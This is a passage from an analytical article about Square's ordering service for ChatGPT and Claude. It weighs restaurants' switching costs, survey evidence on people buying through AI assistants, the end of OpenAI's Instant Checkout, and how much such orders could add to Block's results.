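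With several intermediaries, the earlier formula becomes *n + km*, where *k* is the number of intermediaries that each connect to every assistant. Three intermediaries serving 1,000 restaurants and 4 assistants would need 1,012 links. That is only 8 more than with Square alone, and restaurants would have a choice of provider.

### What a restaurant loses if it leaves Square

A small restaurant is much better off using an intermediary, since few cafés could build their own connections to AI assistants. The realistic alternatives to Square are another company's system or no AI ordering at all. But the more channels Square manages for a restaurant, the harder it becomes for the restaurant to leave, even if Square raises its fees.

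A restaurant that moved to Toast would disappear from Order by Cash App, and so lose its ordering connection to ChatGPT and Claude. It could take orders in Ask Maps through Toast instead. Its Google and Apple listings would presumably remain, but someone would have to update them by hand or connect them to the new system. The restaurant would also have to move its menu, including every size and option, and could no longer send offers to its Cash App followers.

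Replacing only some of Square's tools can also be awkward. In *Does On-Demand Delivery dispatch via the Orders API*, a thread on Square's developer forum, a developer wanted to build a custom website while keeping Square for orders. The developer had found no supported link that would fill a cart on Square Online, Square's website product, and no ordering widget for an outside site. The developer was also unsure whether Square's courier service would work with a custom checkout. These are one developer's findings, but they suggest Square's ordering tools work best when a restaurant uses them together.

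UCP could make it easier for restaurants to switch providers. If Square and Toast both support the finished food standard, an assistant that uses it could read a restaurant's menu and take orders through either company, without needing a new connection when the restaurant switches. The standard also lets a business deal with an assistant without registering first, so in principle a restaurant could publish its own profile and use neither company.

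Few small restaurants would want to run that software, so most would still need a provider. An open standard also doesn't oblige an AI company to accept everyone who follows it. Google, for example, has a waitlist for restaurants. UCP covers the exchange of orders, but not the transfer of a restaurant's customer list or loyalty program members to another provider. An owner who wants to be able to switch providers should keep a separate copy of the menu and ask regulars to join a mailing list the restaurant controls.

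## Whether diners order food through AI assistants

Square's ChatGPT app and Claude plugin are useful to a restaurant only if diners order through them. Plenty of people use ChatGPT, and many ask it what to buy, but far fewer seem to buy anything through it. Published figures often combine these groups.

Ordering food through an AI assistant can involve four separate steps: using an assistant, asking it about restaurants, clicking through to a seller and completing an order. People drop out at every step, so a high figure for one step doesn't mean a high figure for the next.

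In its report on Square's launch, Food On Demand wrote that 49% of American adults use chatbots every week, that more than 40% of consumers turn to AI tools for help with shopping, and that AI shoppers could drive about $385 billion of US online spending by 2030. These figures measure different things, and the first is a misreading.

### Using an AI assistant

The 49% comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults that ran from 17 to 23 February, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 24% use chatbots daily, 25% use them "several times a week or less" and 51% don't use them at all. The 49% therefore covers everyone who uses a chatbot, including people who open one every few months.

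Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude. Square's ChatGPT app therefore has about seven times as many potential users as its Claude plugin. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

These shares have probably risen since February, because ChatGPT's share was only 34% a year earlier. But about seven in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within 12 months.

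Pew found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to look for information, which could include details about restaurants. The other uses in its report range from work and news to medical advice and companionship. Pew did not measure buying, and the report has no separate category for shopping or eating out.

### Asking what to buy or where to eat

The "more than 40%" comes from NielsenIQ's *42% of Consumers Now Use AI Tools to Shop, NIQ Data Shows* (2026). NielsenIQ, a market research company, surveys about 500 American consumers a month. In early 2026 it found that 42% had used at least one AI tool to shop in the past month, but it counted a wide range of tools:

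- 19% used a subscription or automatic reordering for repeat purchases.
- 17% used AI for product recommendations.
- 10% bought or reordered something with a voice assistant.
- 10% used an AI shopping assistant.
- 5% had a fully autonomous AI agent place an order.

The 42% could include a household that has a standing order for dog food but has never opened ChatGPT. The 17% who got recommendations are the closest match to diners who ask an assistant where to eat.

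The wording of a survey question can change the answer a lot. PPC Land noticed that another NielsenIQ release put AI use at 74% for discovering products but 20% for "the shopping process", without explaining the gap. PPC Land guessed that the 74% includes people who merely come across AI while looking for something. Coming across it would be easy, since six in ten adults in the Pew survey read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

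OpenAI has better data on what people ask because it can study the conversations. In its 2025 usage study, people were seeking information in about 24% of ChatGPT conversations, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Restaurant Business' *ChatGPT will (almost) feed you now*. Just over 2% of conversations were about products people can buy, and about 1% were about cooking and recipes.

Restaurant Business describes the 2% as a share of information-seeking conversations, which would make it about 0.5% of all conversations, but OpenAI may have measured it against all conversations. Either way, the figure excludes questions about restaurants, which may fall under general information. The study can't show how people use apps in ChatGPT, because OpenAI published it in September 2025, a month before introducing them.

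ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so even a tiny share of them ordering food through it could be a lot of people. Restaurant Business wrote that more of them are likely asking about restaurants, but nobody seems to have published a count.

### Clicking through to a restaurant

Some people visit a restaurant's website after asking a chatbot. Sterling Douglass, chief executive of the restaurant technology company Chowly, told Restaurant Business that chatbots accounted for 2.5% of visits to Chowly's clients' websites in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before. For a restaurant with 2,000 website visits a month, that would be a rise from 6 visits to 50.

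Douglass expected the share to reach 10% in 2026, which would make AI the second most common source of visits after Google. Chowly does not appear to have published a newer figure, so the 10% is still a forecast.

A visitor may only check the opening hours and leave without ordering. Chowly's share also leaves out people who read a restaurant's name in ChatGPT and then search for it on Google or walk in. It covers only Chowly's clients, and Chowly has an interest in restaurants taking AI seriously.

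Restaurants' sites could get more visits from ChatGPT without more orders going through Order by Cash App, Square's new service, because a diner who follows a link from ChatGPT's web search arrives at the restaurant's site without using the service.

### Completing an order

Surveys differ widely on how many people have bought something through AI. NielsenIQ's 5% for autonomous agents is at the low end, and represents about 25 people if it comes from a single month's sample. *AI is changing how shoppers find products* (Briggs, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of consumers in several countries, conducted in January and February by the advertising company Criteo. In that survey, 47% used AI to compare products, but only 8% used it to place an order.

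The estimate in Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) is much higher, with roughly 23% of Americans having bought something "via AI" in the past month. The bank based this on a survey in which 30% to 40% of AI platform users reported making purchases, and estimated that up to about 50% of Americans used these platforms. Multiplying the two gives 15% to 20%, so the 23% figure probably allows for people who use more than one platform. "Via AI" is also vague, and could include someone who asked ChatGPT to compare two kettles and then bought one from a shop's website.

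The highest figure comes from Omnisend, a marketing software company that surveyed 4,000 people in four countries. According to Chain Store Age's *Artificial intelligence becomes mainstream shopping tool*, 38% of its American respondents had bought something directly inside ChatGPT. This is hard to believe, because if 44% of adults use ChatGPT, as Pew found, more than eight in ten users would have bought something there. Omnisend's respondents may be unusually keen online shoppers, and some probably counted purchases finished on another site.

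Sellers' order records are better evidence than surveys that rely on shoppers' memories. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that Instacart, a grocery delivery company with a ChatGPT app, said in March 2026 that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly through AI agents. Instacart gave no exact number and sells groceries rather than meals, but it is a closer comparison to Square than anything in the surveys.

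Reluctance to let AI make decisions may be one reason fewer people buy through AI assistants than ask them questions. In a January survey of 322 US consumers by the research company Gartner (2026), at most 11% were willing to let AI make purchase decisions, even for low-stakes products such as household supplies. Order by Cash App avoids this objection because the diner still chooses the food and approves the payment.

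### Forecasts for the end of the decade

Food On Demand quoted only the optimistic end of Morgan Stanley's range, which runs from $190 billion to $385 billion. The bank considers a 10% share of US online retail likely by 2030 and a 20% share optimistic.

Bain, a consultancy, forecasts $300 billion to $500 billion by the same year. Its definition includes purchases that an AI agent influenced but did not complete, and excludes those where the shopper used AI only for search or discovery. EMARKETER expects $144.45 billion of retail sales through AI platforms in 2029.

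These forecasts cover online retail, so they are a weak basis for predicting restaurant orders. Morgan Stanley expects groceries and packaged goods to drive the most growth, partly because an assistant could anticipate repeat purchases such as milk or detergent. People ordering dinner are more likely to want something different from last time.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

The largest public test of buying inside a chat was Instant Checkout, the "Buy" button that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025. It started with American sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts and vintage goods. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants soon afterwards.

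Almost none of those merchants joined. On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026).

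Merchants that did take part had poor sales. Etsy, which had millions of items available through the button, told Modern Retail that it did not see a large volume of sales but found ChatGPT valuable for sending people to its website.

Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of Walmart's AI products, told Wired that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) for products sold inside ChatGPT was about a third of the rate for products that required clicking through to Walmart's site.

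Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) put the button's conversion rate below 1%, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%. That would fit Walmart's ratio, but the newsletter gave no source for the figure.

Walmart's comparison was not a controlled experiment. The products sold inside ChatGPT may have differed from the others, and people willing to click through to a shop may already have been keener to buy. Still, a button that removes a step should have raised sales, and Walmart saw the opposite.

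Danker said this was because shoppers did not want to split their purchases. Someone with shampoo and batteries in a Walmart cart had to buy the next item separately in ChatGPT, and worried about getting five boxes instead of one. This would be less of a problem for restaurants, since diners usually buy the whole meal from one place at once.

Instant Checkout also never provided real-time stock information, coupons, loyalty schemes or store pickup, all of which a café needs. An executive at a large retailer told Modern Retail that the service needed these features before it would be ready.

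OpenAI explained its decision in a blog post on 24 March, saying the first version was not as flexible as it wanted. It said it would let merchants use their own checkout and focus ChatGPT on helping people find products. The Information, a technology news site, had earlier attributed the decision to people researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

OpenAI has not entirely abandoned payment in the chat, as its private test of a payment sheet shows, and Google is still trying it. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that the clothing chain Gap was making its products available to buy inside Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

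The episode is partly reassuring for Square, because Order by Cash App probably sends diners to a web page to pay, and Walmart's customers bought more often when they had to do the same. But Instant Checkout also showed that a merchant can be available to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users and still sell very little.

### Where other food companies take payment

Like Walmart, most restaurant chains and delivery companies in ChatGPT let the assistant help the customer choose, but the company takes the payment itself.

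Restaurant Business described the Uber Eats version in October 2025, and DoorDash (2025) announced its own app that December. The newest example is Sweetgreen, a salad chain. PYMNTS's *Sweetgreen Lets AI Take the Order but Keeps the Checkout* (2026) reported on 4 December that Sweetgreen customers could build an order in ChatGPT or Claude.

| Company | What the customer does in the chat | Where the customer pays |
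|---|---|---|
| Uber Eats | Browses nearby restaurants and menus | Uber Eats app |
| DoorDash | Turns a recipe into a grocery list | DoorDash app |
| Starbucks | Picks a drink to suit a mood or the weather | Starbucks app or website |
| Little Caesars | Builds a pizza order | Little Caesars app or website |
| Sweetgreen | Builds an order | Sweetgreen app |
| Order by Cash App | Finds a restaurant and fills a cart | Probably a web page |

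DoorDash's ChatGPT app started with groceries only. To use it, a customer had to find it in ChatGPT's settings, log in to DoorDash and then switch it on in the chat. In March, DoorDash told Modern Retail that it planned to go beyond groceries "eventually".

Bites is an exception. Its founder, Bala Subramaniam, designed the commission-free service for one-click checkout inside the chat.

Companies give several reasons for handling checkout themselves. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research company Circana, told Modern Retail that retailers want to show customers their other products. If ChatGPT handles the whole sale, the retailer only supplies the item. A pizza chain can likewise use its own checkout to suggest garlic bread and sign customers up for rewards.

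Accuracy is another reason. Instacart said its own site lets it show live prices and stock and offer substitutes when an item runs out. Expedia, the travel company, said customers prefer to book with a brand they trust to help if something goes wrong.

An independent café benefits less from this arrangement than Starbucks does. Cash App runs the café's checkout, so Block gets part of the customer relationship that a chain keeps for itself. But most cafés don't have their own app, so they aren't giving up much.

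### Will people add a food app to a chatbot?

Restaurant Business argued against these apps in an opinion column in spring 2026, mainly on the grounds that ordering food is already easy. Large chains have apps and websites, and anyone who can't decide what to eat can look at DoorDash, Uber Eats, Grubhub or Google.

The column also argued that asking ChatGPT for the best pizza in Toledo makes sense, because the person doesn't know where to go. But someone who opens ChatGPT to order from Little Caesars has already chosen the restaurant and could just open the chain's app. Only people who use both ChatGPT and Little Caesars heavily are likely to connect them, according to the column, and there can't be many.

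The column argued that restaurants can use their own websites to help customers who do need it with a complicated order. Shipley Do-Nuts, for example, has a chat bar that works out how many doughnuts and coffees a group needs and puts them in the cart. The column compared the rush into ChatGPT to Wendy's and Chipotle's move in 2021 and 2022 into the metaverse, a set of 3-D virtual worlds that few customers ever visited.

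This argument is strong against an app for a single chain but weaker against Order by Cash App, which covers many restaurants and can help a diner who hasn't picked one. The diner adds it once instead of adding a separate app for every café in the neighbourhood. Morgan Kuntze, who leads global partnerships at Block, said the aim was to spare restaurants "an impossible game of catch-up".

A general ordering app could reach more people than a single pizza chain's app. For a rough comparison, suppose that 10% of adults order from the chain in a month and 70% order from some local restaurant. Suppose also that 44% of each group use ChatGPT and that 1 in 50 of those users add the relevant app. Apart from Pew's 44%, these numbers are invented. The chain's app would reach about 0.09% of adults and the general app about 0.6%, which is seven times as many but still fewer than 1 in 100.

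Uber Eats and ChatGPT's own web search also cover many restaurants, and diners can use the web search without adding an app. To stand out, Square's Order by Cash App would have to offer something more, such as lower menu prices or local restaurants that aren't on the delivery apps.

Subramaniam thinks that ordering in chatbots is "just a question of time", because purchases follow people's attention. Instant Checkout is evidence that they don't follow automatically, since ChatGPT already had people's attention and they bought elsewhere. Diners can change how they order, but they will need a reason to, and saving a few taps on a sandwich order may not be enough.

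### How many orders would show up in Block's results

Block does not appear to have disclosed how many orders have come through AI assistants. The second quarter ended the day before Square announced the launch, so Block's letter for that quarter could hardly have included a figure. Executives discussed the results with analysts some weeks later, but the summary in StatementDog's *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call, covers several of Block's own AI products and not orders from ChatGPT or Claude.

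The third quarter was the first in which these orders could have affected Block's results. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that Dorsey credited Neighborhoods with helping Cash App grow. Neither their article nor the longer one by 品傳媒 includes a figure for orders placed through AI assistants.

Shaju and Srivastava also reported that Block expects its first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter. This probably doesn't refer to restaurant orders, because Square has earned processing fees on those since July, which is in the third quarter. On the second-quarter call, executives talked about ways to charge for Managerbot and for Moneybot, its counterpart in Cash App.

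Square's payment volume gives a sense of how many orders it would take to matter. Sellers took $76.4 billion in the third quarter, and 0.1% of that is $76.4 million. The number of orders needed depends on their average size, including tax and tip:

| Average order | Orders in the quarter | Orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 5.09 million | 55,400 |
| $30 | 2.55 million | 27,700 |
| $60 | 1.27 million | 13,800 |

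At $30 an order, about 850,000 people would each have to order once a month. That is about 1 in 180 of the 152.9 million people EMARKETER forecasts will use AI platforms in the United States this year. If 100,000 restaurants took part, a number made up for this example, each would get about two orders a week.

Block's Neighborhoods programme shows how hard it is for a new service to reach 0.1%. Block reported that by June, sellers in the programme were taking payments at a rate of $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter. Followers accounted for an average of 10% of a seller's payments after three quarters in the programme. If every seller had reached that level, followers would have spent about $25 million a quarter, a third of what AI orders would need to reach 0.1%. Block also promotes Neighborhoods inside its own app, which tens of millions of people use.

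Block would earn very little even if AI orders reached 0.1%. On Square's free plan, the fees on 2.55 million orders of $30 would come to about $3.3 million. If Block kept 39¢ an order after card costs, it would make about $1 million, compared with Square's gross profit of $1.16 billion for the quarter. Block might not mention an amount that small, whether the service was growing quickly or hardly anyone was using it.
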